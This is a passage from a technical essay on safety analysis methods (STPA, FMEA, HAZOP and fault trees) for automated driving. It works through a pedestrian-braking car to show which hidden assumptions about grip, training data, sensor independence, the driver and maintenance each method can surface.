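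The lists help less with assumption B, that pedestrians resemble those in the training data and cross the road as they did. The lists include sensors that can't provide the necessary information, unexpected conditions around a sensor, and mistaken predictions of future behaviour. An analyst who follows them will ask what kinds of pedestrian the camera might fail to recognise, but needs to know the streets and the training images to think of someone under a large umbrella or someone stepping backwards off the kerb.

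Assumption C is the easiest to miss. To explain U1, the analyst has to account for two missing detections, but could give them separate causes, such as an umbrella that confuses the network and a faulty radar. The combination then looks too rare to worry about. None of the scenario prompts is specifically about a single cause that affects both sensors. The diagram doesn't help much either, because the van blocks the view through its position, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that control structures don't usually show physical or geometric relationships. They do warn about false independence, but in their chapter on warning signs, so an analyst who has read only the chapter on the four steps won't have seen it. Their example is the Deepwater Horizon oil well's blowout preventer, whose backup units shared a way of failing.

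### What the method leaves to the analyst

The scenarios depend heavily on who writes them. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, calls writing them the most challenging step because it relies on engineering knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. STPA's developers have been working on the problem. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, proposes starting with a few high-level scenarios and refining them, partly to make the results depend less on the analyst. Thomas's aims in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) include giving more guidance to newcomers who get stuck and providing a way to review a set of scenarios for gaps.

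Gaps in the control structure are harder to review, because an analyst won't examine the commands of a controller that isn't in the diagram. The table for the braking car leaves out the workshops that replace windscreens, so no entry will cover a mechanic who refits the camera at a slightly different angle. This is one of the more likely ways for assumption E to become false.

Leveson and Thomas reply that a team can begin with an incomplete diagram, since the later steps help reveal missing commands and feedback. They add that mistaking a command for feedback does little harm, because the analyst examines both. This reply works well for missing or misdrawn arrows between controllers already in the diagram, but less well for a controller no one has thought of. Their general model does include a box for outside influences, with maintenance as an example, but they call the model "almost surely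 incomplete" and warn against using it as a checklist.

Involving more people is one remedy. Stefanakos and colleagues worked out the X-ray procedure with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity before they began the hazard analysis. Patients may encounter the robot only once every three years, so the team couldn't treat them as trained operators.

STPA can also miss false beliefs about the environment, because none of its four steps tests the answers to its questions against the world. If the braking car's engineers believe that streets are either dry or wet, they will write contexts only for dry and wet streets, and the finished table will be consistent but omit icy streets.

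Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, acknowledges that the method relies on the analyst to identify the relevant conditions and their possible values, but argues that no method can avoid this task and that it is better done openly than by accident. He suggests deriving the conditions from the hazards. For a radiotherapy machine that might irradiate the wrong part of a patient, the analyst starts with the area about to receive radiation, breaks this down into the patient's position and the beam's aim, and then breaks those down further. For H1, the same procedure would lead from "safe distance" to stopping distance, and then to speed and grip. The engineers would learn from it that grip matters, but not that the town's streets freeze in January.

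In MIT slides of frequently asked questions (2024), Leveson answers the question of how to know that an analysis is complete by saying that there are always unknown unknowns and flawed assumptions. The introduction to the *STPA Handbook* is less cautious, saying that STPA can identify early in development "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. Both statements can be true, because a method can find some surprises without finding all of them, but only the slides correctly convey that a finished analysis still leaves some undiscovered.

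### How quickly the tables grow

Each condition the analyst adds multiplies the number of contexts. Thomas illustrates this with a controller for train doors. Whether it is dangerous not to open the doors depends on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. These four conditions, with two possible values each, give 16 combinations, which Thomas condenses to six rows because some conditions make others irrelevant.

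A real controller has sensor readings instead of these plain facts. The more detailed version has ten, including three from speed sensors and others for fire, smoke and toxic gas. Even with only two values each, they produce 1,024 combinations. Thomas calls the manual procedure a "brute-force" approach and proposes that software generate the large tables from the small ones and then simplify them. This makes the number of rows manageable, but the software uses only the conditions people enter, so if no one enters ice, no row will include it.

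The list of causes can also be long. Hawkins cites an STPA analysis that identified more than 1,000 causal factors for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Negating each factor would give the team more than 1,000 assumptions, and they would need a way to decide which to check first.

### When no company sees the whole system

An analyst needs access to the complete system to draw a complete control structure, and such access is rare in the car industry. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, note that ISO 21448 and the UNECE regulation on automated lane keeping recommend STPA, but that the method's guidelines contain little on how to divide the work between a carmaker and its suppliers.

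In interviews between January and March 2023, 12 of 14 safety experts from Swedish industry confirmed that carmakers and suppliers don't fully share technical information with each other. The experts averaged 15 years of experience with cars and 12 with safety. Twelve also said that a subsystem supplier doesn't receive the definition of the vehicle function its product belongs to, which it needs to set the boundaries of the analysis. Eleven said that a supplier has access only to information about its own part, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios.

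A supplier in this position can't identify the vehicle's hazards, so it can't complete the first step of STPA. For the second step it would have to guess how the rest of the car works, and Nouri and colleagues warn that incorrect guesses can make the analysis wrong. These guesses could also become new undocumented assumptions. Nouri and colleagues also point out that STPA's terms don't match those of the car industry's standards, and that its guidelines don't systematically link the carmaker's analysis to the supplier's.

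Their solution is a variant called Sub-STPA, in which the carmaker analyses the whole vehicle and passes safety requirements down to the supplier. The supplier begins with those requirements instead of losses and hazards, and models only its own subsystem. For a camera-based detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. When the interviewers presented both versions without saying which was the original, 11 of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier.

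The counts are good evidence that the obstacles are common, at least among people with this background, but weaker evidence for the remedy. The experts chose between two worked examples in an interview and didn't carry out either analysis, so no one measured which version finds more.

Leveson and Thomas had offered a partial answer five years earlier. They recommend starting with an abstract control structure, before the details are settled, and deriving requirements for the parts from it. A supplier could then receive its requirements without seeing the rest of the design. Nouri and colleagues object that analysts following the *STPA Handbook* go on to replace each abstract block with a detailed one, until everything is in a single diagram that every company would have to share.

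Sub-STPA avoids the shared diagram, but a requirement can pass between companies without the assumptions behind it. Suppose the braking car's detector comes from a supplier. The carmaker asks for detection at 35 metres without saying that this is far enough only on a road with good grip. The supplier meets the requirement in its tests but doesn't mention that none of the people in its images carried an umbrella. Even if each company completes its own analysis correctly, assumptions A and B will be missing from the safety case unless the companies share them.

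## FMEA and HAZOP: asking how each part can fail or deviate

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and the Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) are decades older than STPA. In an FMEA, analysts list the parts or functions of a system and work out how each could fail and what the effects would be. In a HAZOP, a team considers what each flow or function is meant to do and how it could deviate from that. Engineers developed both methods for physical equipment. A neural network that detects pedestrians is harder to analyse because it can miss someone even when every part is working.

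### How an FMEA works

Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, trace FMEA to the US military in 1949 and credit Ford with adapting it for cars. A later military standard, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), defines the main terms. A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself, such as a camera pointing to one side. The failure cause in that case might be a cracked mount. Analysts trace the failure effects, or consequences, from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system.

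Analysts can list either parts or functions. A design FMEA usually goes through the parts in the detailed design, such as the camera, its cable and the brake pump. A functional FMEA goes through what the system must do, such as detecting pedestrians, so it can start before anyone has chosen the parts. The terms overlap in the car industry, where "design FMEA" means any FMEA of the product rather than of the manufacturing process.

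Three rows for the car that brakes for pedestrians might look like this:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Worst effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: supplies images of the road | Points to one side | Knock to the mount | Car hits a pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Network: detects pedestrians | Misses a pedestrian | Person unlike those in the training images | Car hits a pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
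| Brakes: slow the car | Less force than commanded | Fluid leak | Car hits a pedestrian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Severity (S) rates a failure's worst effect, occurrence (O) rates how often the failure happens, and detection (D) rates how hard it is to catch in advance. Each score runs from 1 to 5. Their product, the risk priority number (RPN), runs from 1 to 125, and a team would normally deal with the highest numbers first.

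The direction of the detection scale is easy to confuse. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses it both ways in analysing a collision avoidance system much like the braking car. The paper defines 5 as a very high chance that existing checks will catch the cause. But its table gives a 4 to a software defect that reviews and tests have only a 20–39% chance of catching, so a high score there means the cause is hard to catch.

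### The assumption behind a score

The occurrence score for "misses a pedestrian" comes from a test set. Suppose the team scores miss rates of 1% to 3% as 2 and rates of 10% to 30% as 4. The network missed 2% of the pedestrians in its tests, so its occurrence score is 2 and the RPN is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. But all the test images show daylight, and the car's ODD doesn't exclude night driving. If the network misses 15% of pedestrians at night, occurrence rises to 4 and the RPN to 60, which ranks the network above the camera.

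Someone reading the original table would see the 2 but not that it applies to daylight. The detection score, D, also depends on an unstated assumption of daylight. If the team's main check is a test on daylight images, it will almost certainly miss a problem with night driving, so D should be 5 and the RPN 100.

Coarse scales can hide smaller errors. In the earlier example, pedestrians with large umbrellas raised the true miss rate from 2% to about 2.6% on average, which still scores 2. A single row for all weather would not show that the rate on a wet day was 19.4%, which scores 4.

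Tying each score to a stated frequency helps because a reviewer can then ask where the frequency came from. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this with an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% ("failure unlikely") to above 5% ("failures inevitable"). Under the Department of Defense standard, contractors should also try to record all their assumptions before starting the analysis, and document any they add later. A team that followed this advice could write "occurrence scores assume daylight" at the front of its report, but only if it had noticed that the images show only daylight.

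Multiplying the scores can also give very different failures the same RPN. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failure modes on 1-to-10 scales. One can kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3), while the other is a minor annoyance that inspectors seldom catch (3 × 8 × 10). Both have an RPN of 240. According to the preview of AIAG (2008), the manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, had already suggested that companies not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. A joint handbook with the German car industry, announced in AIAG (2019), replaced the RPN with an "action priority" table that gives the most weight to severity.

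This change would help the braking car's engineers, because a failure that can kill someone would no longer drop down the list just for seeming rare. But occurrence is still one of the inputs, so they wouldn't find out from it that the test set lacks night images.

### How a HAZOP works

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed HAZOP for chemical plants. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes the procedure. The team first defines the system's boundaries and intended functions, then divides the system into sections. In each section, the team combines a guide word with a parameter to produce a deviation. For example, "more" and "flow" give "increased flow". The standard guide words include "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Teams add words such as "early" and "late" for timing.

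The team then meets to discuss each deviation. If it could lead to an accident, the members look for possible causes, list the existing safeguards and decide whether these are adequate. The team should include people with different expertise. For the braking car, these might be a developer of the detector, a brake specialist, a driver and a mechanic who replaces windscreens. This mix helps the team find undocumented assumptions, because a condition that is obvious to the mechanic may never have occurred to the developer.

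Suppose the team examines the detector's output. The intended behaviour is that the network reports every person in the car's path by the time they are 35 metres away. Three of the guide words might give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less | The network reports a pedestrian only at 20 metres. | A large umbrella hides the person's outline. |
| Late | The network reports a pedestrian one second after they come into range. | The network misses the person in the first few images. |
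| Other than | The network places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road. | A mechanic has refitted the camera at a slightly different angle. |

For a pedestrian who is standing still, "less" and "late" describe the same event. The car covers 15 metres in a second, so detecting the pedestrian a second late means detecting them 15 metres closer. Both guide words are still worth using because they lead to different ideas, and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that guide words are meant to stimulate ideas and start discussion. "Less" makes people think about what is hard to see at a distance, while "late" makes them think about processing time and people who appear suddenly.

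The team also has to decide how late a detection can be before it is dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one missed detection may do no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but repeated misses can make a collision unavoidable. If the braking car's camera takes ten images a second, each miss before the first detection means the car travels another 1.5 metres before it brakes. The car has about 11 metres to spare on dry asphalt, so it can still stop in time after seven misses in a row, but not after eight. Eight misses in a row are more likely than the average miss rate suggests, because the network tends to repeat its errors.

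"Less" leads to a similar calculation. Detection at 30 metres would still be safe on dry asphalt, but on packed snow even the intended 35 metres is too short. A team that asks how much detection range the car can safely lose may therefore discover that the design relies on the road's grip.

Teikari also describes a version of HAZOP for software, in which the team considers qualities such as accuracy and robustness instead of flow and pressure. Robustness includes working correctly "despite some violation of the assumptions in its specification". To consider robustness, the team has to find out what the assumptions are, but a network trained on images may have no specification to look them up in.

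### Which of the five assumptions the prompts reach

Neither method has a prompt for every assumption in the braking example:

| Assumption | FMEA | HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| A: enough grip | Only if the team lists "stop within 35 metres" as a function | "Less" applied to the car's deceleration |
| B: pedestrians resemble the training data | Only if "misses a pedestrian" counts as a failure mode | "Less" or "late" applied to the detector's output |
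| C: the sensors miss people independently | No direct prompt | No direct prompt |
| D: an attentive driver | Only if the team questions what limits the effect | "No" or "late" applied to the driver's braking |
| E: detector and camera unchanged | For the camera mount, yes; for software updates, only if they are in scope | "Other than" applied to the detector's output |

Whether a team finds Assumption A depends on where it applies the prompts. The road isn't part of the car, so it has no row in a design FMEA, and the row for the brakes covers leaks and worn pads. Analysing the detector's errors doesn't help much either. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use road friction as their example of a condition that affects whether a lack of braking leads to harm but not what the camera sees. The HAZOP team above found the assumption only because someone calculated a stopping distance.

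Assumption C is the hardest for both methods to find because analysts usually consider one failure or deviation at a time. Sulaman and colleagues call this a general limitation of FMEA. The radar is likely to appear in the analysis as a safeguard, and a HAZOP team is supposed to ask whether each safeguard is adequate. A member who asks whether a parked van would also block the radar will find the assumption, but none of the guide words prompts that question.

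The FMEA paperwork can even make C harder to spot. The Department of Defense standard requires a list of "single failure points", meaning failures that would disable the system and that no backup or alternative procedure compensates for. The network wouldn't be on this list, because the radar backs it up. A team might also leave it off because the driver can brake. The first reason depends on C and the second on D, but neither reason would appear in the finished list.

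Bagschik and colleagues' version of HAZOP has a related gap. They developed it for a driverless vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway and protects them from traffic. They combined possible malfunctions with descriptions of the surroundings, including some outside the vehicle's intended operating conditions. This is a good way to find an assumption like A, because it considers a vehicle without faults in bad weather. But to keep the number of combinations manageable, they followed ISO 26262 in leaving out multiple failures. Because they counted unsuitable conditions as a failure, they also left out cases where the vehicle malfunctions in bad weather. For the braking car, this rule would exclude the case where both sensors miss a pedestrian at night.

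### Whether a network that works as trained has failed

Suppose someone steps into the road under a large umbrella and the network doesn't detect them. The camera is working, the processor has done every calculation correctly, and the trained network always gives this output for that image. The network has no obvious failure mode, in the sense that an analyst would find no faulty part and there is no detailed specification for the output to contradict.

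The car industry's standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and leaves "functional insufficiencies" to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The introduction to ISO 21448 identifies machine learning as an area where such insufficiencies are particularly relevant. It also acknowledges that one could interpret an insufficiency as a systematic fault, so the boundary is partly conventional.

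Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, see less difficulty. They accept that learned components can have unusual faults, such as a flawed training set. But they argue that these faults can only raise the error rate, which leads to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. They conclude that the existing methods of failure analysis apply, because most failures of ordinary software take the same form.

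This helps engineers fill in the failure mode column, but it helps less when they disagree about which outputs are incorrect. Later in the paper, Salay and colleagues ask what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The right output is clear for a person under an umbrella, but less so for a cyclist pushing a bike on foot.

Other researchers have also treated poor performance as a failure. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) lists "out-of-distribution sample", an input unlike the training data, as a failure mode of a detector whose code has run successfully. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) lists several types of error, including missed detections, wrong locations and excessive computation time. These are close to what the HAZOP team found with "less", "other than" and "late". So a functional FMEA can include insufficient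 performance, and its rows may closely resemble those of a HAZOP.

The cause is harder to specify. "Misses a pedestrian" is one failure mode with an unlimited number of possible causes, and assumption B concerns those causes. The FMEA table above gives the cause as "person unlike those in the training images", which is correct, but engineers couldn't test for it without deciding which people to photograph. ISO 21448 has a more useful concept, the triggering condition, which is a specific set of circumstances that exposes an insufficiency. For example, a team can test the triggering condition "large umbrella, seen from the front, in rain" once someone has thought of it.

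*Monitoring of Perception Systems* suggests that engineers can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to the list. This suits the paper's purpose of detecting faults while the system is running, because a monitor can raise an alarm even if the cause is unknown. It is less useful in a safety case, because an entry for unknown failures doesn't identify what the engineers have assumed.

### What engineers use for automated driving

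According to Hawkins's guidance for the University of York, engineers most often adopt HAZOP and STPA to analyse the hazards of autonomous driving. ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies, but Hawkins reports that none has proved particularly effective, mainly because a car can encounter so many different situations. He considers STPA suitable because it deals with dynamic control and hazards that arise without a failure. HAZOP starts from deviations in behaviour, which can have causes other than a broken part.

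Bagschik and colleagues give more specific reasons for doubting FMEA at this stage. Classical FMEA requires a detailed design, which doesn't exist when engineers first look for hazards. It can show how a system fails but doesn't cover the effects on the surroundings. For a driverless vehicle, those effects are hard to study because it is difficult to assemble a representative set of scenes.

Hawkins doesn't give figures for how often engineers use each method, so his ranking is best read as an expert's judgement. The ranking concerns finding hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, and FMEA remains a sensible way to examine individual parts such as a camera mount or a brake pump. Sulaman and colleagues also found that FMEA gave results similar to those of STPA on their collision avoidance system. Teams can also combine the methods. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering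 System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies HAZOP, functional FMEA and STPA to a system that keeps a car in its lane.

Hawkins also has reservations about HAZOP, because the method depends on how people interpret the guide words and there is little advice on adapting them to autonomous driving or accounting for the situations a vehicle may meet. Bagschik and colleagues wrote their own guide words for perception, planning and action, such as "physically not possible" for a planned turn. They used very broad categories for the surroundings, and classed the weather only as valid or invalid. A team that did the same for the braking car would still have to decide whether a cold, dry night with patches of ice counts as valid.

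## Fault tree analysis: working back from an accident

Analysts using FMEA and HAZOP usually consider one failure or deviation at a time, so they can miss accidents that happen only when several things go wrong together. Fault tree analysis (FTA) is designed to find such combinations. The analyst starts with an accident or dangerous state, works back to its causes, and draws them as a logic diagram. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and engineers later adopted it for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

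### Drawing the tree

The top event is the one the analyst wants to prevent. Gates beneath it show how its causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, while at an AND gate, all of them must occur. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, advise analysts to work down the tree in small steps, identifying only the immediate causes each time. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the top event might be "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". An analyst who went straight from there to "the network misses the pedestrian" would leave out the radar, the driver and the brakes. Smaller steps might produce this tree:

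- The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path (OR)
  - The brakes do not respond
  - Neither the controller nor the driver commands braking (AND)
    - The driver does not press the brake pedal
    - The controller does not command braking (OR)
      - The controller ignores a detection
      - Neither sensor reports the pedestrian (AND)
        - The network misses the pedestrian
        - The radar misses the pedestrian

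### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by writing the tree as an equation, in which "+" means "or" and "·" means "and":

*T = b + h·(k + n·r) = b + h·k + h·n·r*

Here *T* is the top event, *b* is the brakes not responding, *h* is the human driver not braking, *k* is the controller ignoring a detection, and *n* and *r* are misses by the network and the radar. The three terms on the right are the minimal cut sets. The first contains only *b*, so the brakes are a single point of failure.

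To estimate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events in each minimal cut set and adds the products. This sum is an overestimate when cut sets can occur together, but the error is tiny for rare events.

Suppose that in an encounter with a pedestrian, the brakes fail once in 10 million times, the controller fails to act on a detection once in a million, and the driver fails to brake once in 10. The network and the radar each miss the pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. To keep the arithmetic simple, this network is much better than the one in the earlier examples, which missed 2% of pedestrians.

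| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 1/10,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Controller, driver | 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Network, radar, driver | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 10 million |

The total is 3 in 10 million. The two sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters, which makes the radar look like an excellent backup.

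### The assumption in the multiplication

Teikari gives a formula for multiplying probabilities within a cut set if the basic events are independent. The AND gate doesn't require independence, because it represents only that both sensors must miss. The analyst makes assumption C, that the camera and radar miss pedestrians independently, when multiplying their miss rates.

The chance that both miss is always the network's miss rate times the radar's miss rate *for pedestrians the network has missed*. By multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, the analyst assumes that the radar detects those pedestrians as reliably as it detects everyone else. But they are not a typical sample, and many may be in heavy rain or behind parked vans, where the radar has trouble too.

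Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several parts fail at about the same time. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, in which *β* is the fraction of each part's failures that come from a shared cause. If each sensor misses with probability *p*, the chance that both miss is about

*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

With *p* = 1/1,000 and *β* = 1/10, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The joint miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives a more extreme example, with three parts that each fail once in 1,000 times. All three would fail together once in a billion times if they were independent, but once in 100,000 if just 1% of failures had a common cause.

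To include the shared cause in the braking car's tree, the analyst adds a basic event such as "heavy rain hides the pedestrian from both sensors". This creates a new minimal cut set containing only the rain event and the driver event. Its probability is 1 in 100,000, which raises the total from 3 in 10 million to about the same figure. The new event also puts assumption C in the written analysis, where a reviewer can dispute the value of *β*.

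The driver may not be independent of the sensors either. Rain that hides a pedestrian from a camera can also hide them from the driver. If neither sensor detects anyone, the car gives no warning, so a 1 in 10 chance that the driver doesn't brake, taken from trials with a warning, would be too optimistic. Vesely and colleagues recommend stating such dependencies in the events. Here the event would become "the driver does not brake, given that there is no warning".

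Engineers would need a lot of data to show that *β* is small enough to ignore. Even if only 1 in 1,000 misses had a shared cause, the joint miss rate would be twice the independent estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 network misses, none of them shared with the radar. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, that means about 3 million encounters.

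Analysts may not think to check a camera and a radar for common causes of failure. NASA's rule of thumb is to include common causes for identical active parts, such as two pumps of the same specification, though its handbook also advises including them when in doubt. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the parts at risk as usually similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. This description fits the two sensors better, because they have the same task and cover the same street.

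NASA's examples of common causes are flawed designs or materials, installation errors, maintenance errors and harsh environments. Heavy rain counts as a harsh environment. A parked van doesn't fit any of these categories, because neither sensor has a defect and the environment isn't harsh. An analyst who looks only for causes of broken equipment could therefore include rain in the tree but leave out the van.

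Engineers can also create a dependency by connecting two parts that were separate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) considers vehicles with a learned layer and a separate safety layer, and warns that faults may spread if the safety layer uses the learned layer's output. For example, the braking car's engineers might use the network's detections to filter out false alarms from the radar. The filter could then remove a pedestrian that the radar detected but the network missed. The paper gives conditions under which such sharing preserves the safety guarantees, using a generalised fault tree in which each link passes on a fault with some probability instead of always.

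### Which of the five assumptions the tree leads to

FTA is the first method so far that directly prompts analysts to examine assumption C, because every AND gate raises the question of whether one cause could produce all its inputs. Assumption D, the attentive driver, also has a place in the tree, because anyone estimating how often the driver fails to brake has to consider how attentive drivers are.

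Assumption A, that the road has enough grip, is missing from the tree because of the choice of top event. On packed snow the car brakes but still slides into the pedestrian. If the top event were "the car hits a pedestrian in its path", the tree would need another branch for a car that brakes but doesn't stop in time, and that branch would include a slippery road as a cause.

Pai found a similar problem in an earlier fault tree for the aircraft braking system that looks for no-entry signs. The tree equated a missing alert with loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing because the network hasn't recognised the sign, even though the equipment is available.

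For assumption B, that pedestrians resemble those in the training data, the tree stops at "the network misses the pedestrian". As in an FMEA, the analyst has to think of causes such as a large umbrella. The same is true of assumption E, that the detector and camera are unchanged. NASA's list of human errors includes miscalibrated equipment and parts that no one realigned after a test, which could remind an analyst of a badly refitted camera, but a software update is easier to overlook.

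NASA states that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Analysts also deliberately exclude some causes when they set the tree's scope. Teikari gives the example of a nuclear plant analysis that assumes external power is always available, an assumption he calls unwise. The finished diagram does not show such an exclusion, but a reader can challenge it if the analyst records it.

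An analyst can also reverse the logic to get a success tree, which shows the conditions that would prevent the top event. For the braking car, one sufficient set is that the brakes respond, the controller acts on detections, and the radar detects the pedestrian. This helps turn causes into written assumptions, much like negating an STPA loss scenario. But it wouldn't reveal assumption C in the original tree, because independence is a relationship between two events, not an event that can occur or not.

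### A failure rate for a neural network

Hardware parts often have known failure rates, but Teikari argues that software can't have a failure rate because it is deterministic. He advises using the fault tree to look for logical errors, without calculating probabilities. A trained network is deterministic too, so by his argument the event "the network misses the pedestrian" shouldn't have a probability.

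Pai departs from this practice by including the network's poor performance in the aircraft's fault tree as a basic event, whose probability is the network's average error rate. That rate applies only to a particular mix of scenes.

Averaging over scenes can hide a dependency between sensors. Suppose that 1% of the braking car's encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians. In other weather, each misses about 1 in 2,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000 for each sensor. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, they both miss the same pedestrian about once in 40,000 encounters, which is 25 times the estimate from multiplying the averages. An analyst could avoid this error by doing the calculation separately for each kind of weather, but would first have to know that weather matters.

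Pai's calculation shows how much a safety requirement can depend on assuming independence. The fault tree allows the aircraft's system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai treats the images as independent and concludes that the network can be allowed to miss the sign in up to 10% of them. At that rate, it would miss the sign in seven or more of the 12 images only about once in 20,000 operations, well within the limit.

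But the network tends to repeat its errors from one image to the next. In the extreme case, it would miss a sign in all 12 images or in none. A miss rate of 10% per image would then mean missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting requirements as long as they don't assume it when verifying them. Tests must therefore use realistic sequences of images. This argument works if the team also tests how often the system misses a sign over a whole sequence. If the team checks only the 10% figure, its safety claim still depends on the images being independent.

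### Adding weather and uncertainty

Some recent fault trees include the performance limits covered by ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), the SOTIF guidelines include a similar method, cause tree analysis.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a fault tree for a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian, and attached operating conditions to its events. The conditions for detecting an obstacle include rain and fog, and those for braking include speed and a wet, snowy or sandy road. The braking car's engineers would find assumption A this way even if their top event were "the car does not brake", because they would have to list the road surfaces on which the brakes must work.

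An ordinary fault tree is a poor fit for weather because each event in it either happens or doesn't. If "bad weather" is directly below an OR gate, detection fails in the tree every time it rains. In the master's thesis *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) deals with this by converting the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on those that influence it. Weather can then be sunny, cloudy, rainy or foggy, and rain can make a missed object more likely without making it certain.

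In Dai's model of failed object detection, the probability of bad weather rises from 37.8% to 45.8% once we know that detection has failed, and the probability of a blocked view rises from 49.5% to 58.7%. Dai describes these conditions as the most significant contributors. However, the higher figures are how often each condition is present when detection fails, not the share of failures it causes. The increases imply that failure is about 1.4 times as likely in bad weather as in good weather, and about 1.5 times as likely with a blocked view as with a clear one.

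The starting probabilities came from tests on a driving dataset, published research and expert judgement, so their values are uncertain. The model also contains a version of assumption C. Camera errors and lidar (laser sensor) errors are below an AND gate, and Dai concludes that the system can tolerate the loss of one sensor. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause of both errors, but the extra links Dai describes connect weather and blocked views to missed objects, not to the two sensor errors.

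Dai's other model, of collisions, attributes 46% of the collision risk to perception. We can learn little about the real system from this figure, because it mostly reflects how finely Dai divided each part of the car. Dai initially assigned the failure rates at random, subject to a fixed total, and the final rates of individual events were all fairly similar. Of the 18 events that could each cause a collision alone, eight (44%) concerned perception. A tree with more events for the brakes would have made the brakes look more dangerous.

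## What comparisons of the methods have found

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared their method, STPA, with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other older methods. They report that in all of these evaluations STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, plus many more. In some cases, they add, analysts who did not know that the system had already had an accident found its cause only with STPA. They also report that STPA took much less time and money. The earlier *STPA Primer* calls the causes that STPA identifies a "superset".

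If this claim is right, a team looking for undocumented assumptions can use STPA alone. But Leveson and Thomas, who left references out of their handbook on purpose, support the claim only with a footnote about workshop presentations. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats much of the claim and cites the handbook for it.

Sulaman and colleagues summarise some earlier comparisons. An STPA analysis of the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, identified all the causes in the fault trees used to certify it, plus others in the software and in how the parts fitted together. STPA also produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons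 with methods like FMEA.

Both comparisons were also between a new analysis and a finished one. They are good evidence that STPA can add to an existing analysis, but weaker evidence that it could replace one, because a team that has read the old analysis is unlikely to miss what is in it.

### Counting what each method finds

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided this problem by having people with no stake in the result do new analyses. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students analysed a controller for train doors, an anti-lock braking system, and the aircraft collision warning system TCAS. Each group used each method once and analysed each system once, so no method was always used on the easiest system. After two hours of training in a method,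 a group had two hours to list the system's software safety requirements.

| Average per group report | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements ("recall") | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

With STPA, the groups reported nearly twice as many requirements as with FTA. The differences in recall between all three methods were statistically significant.

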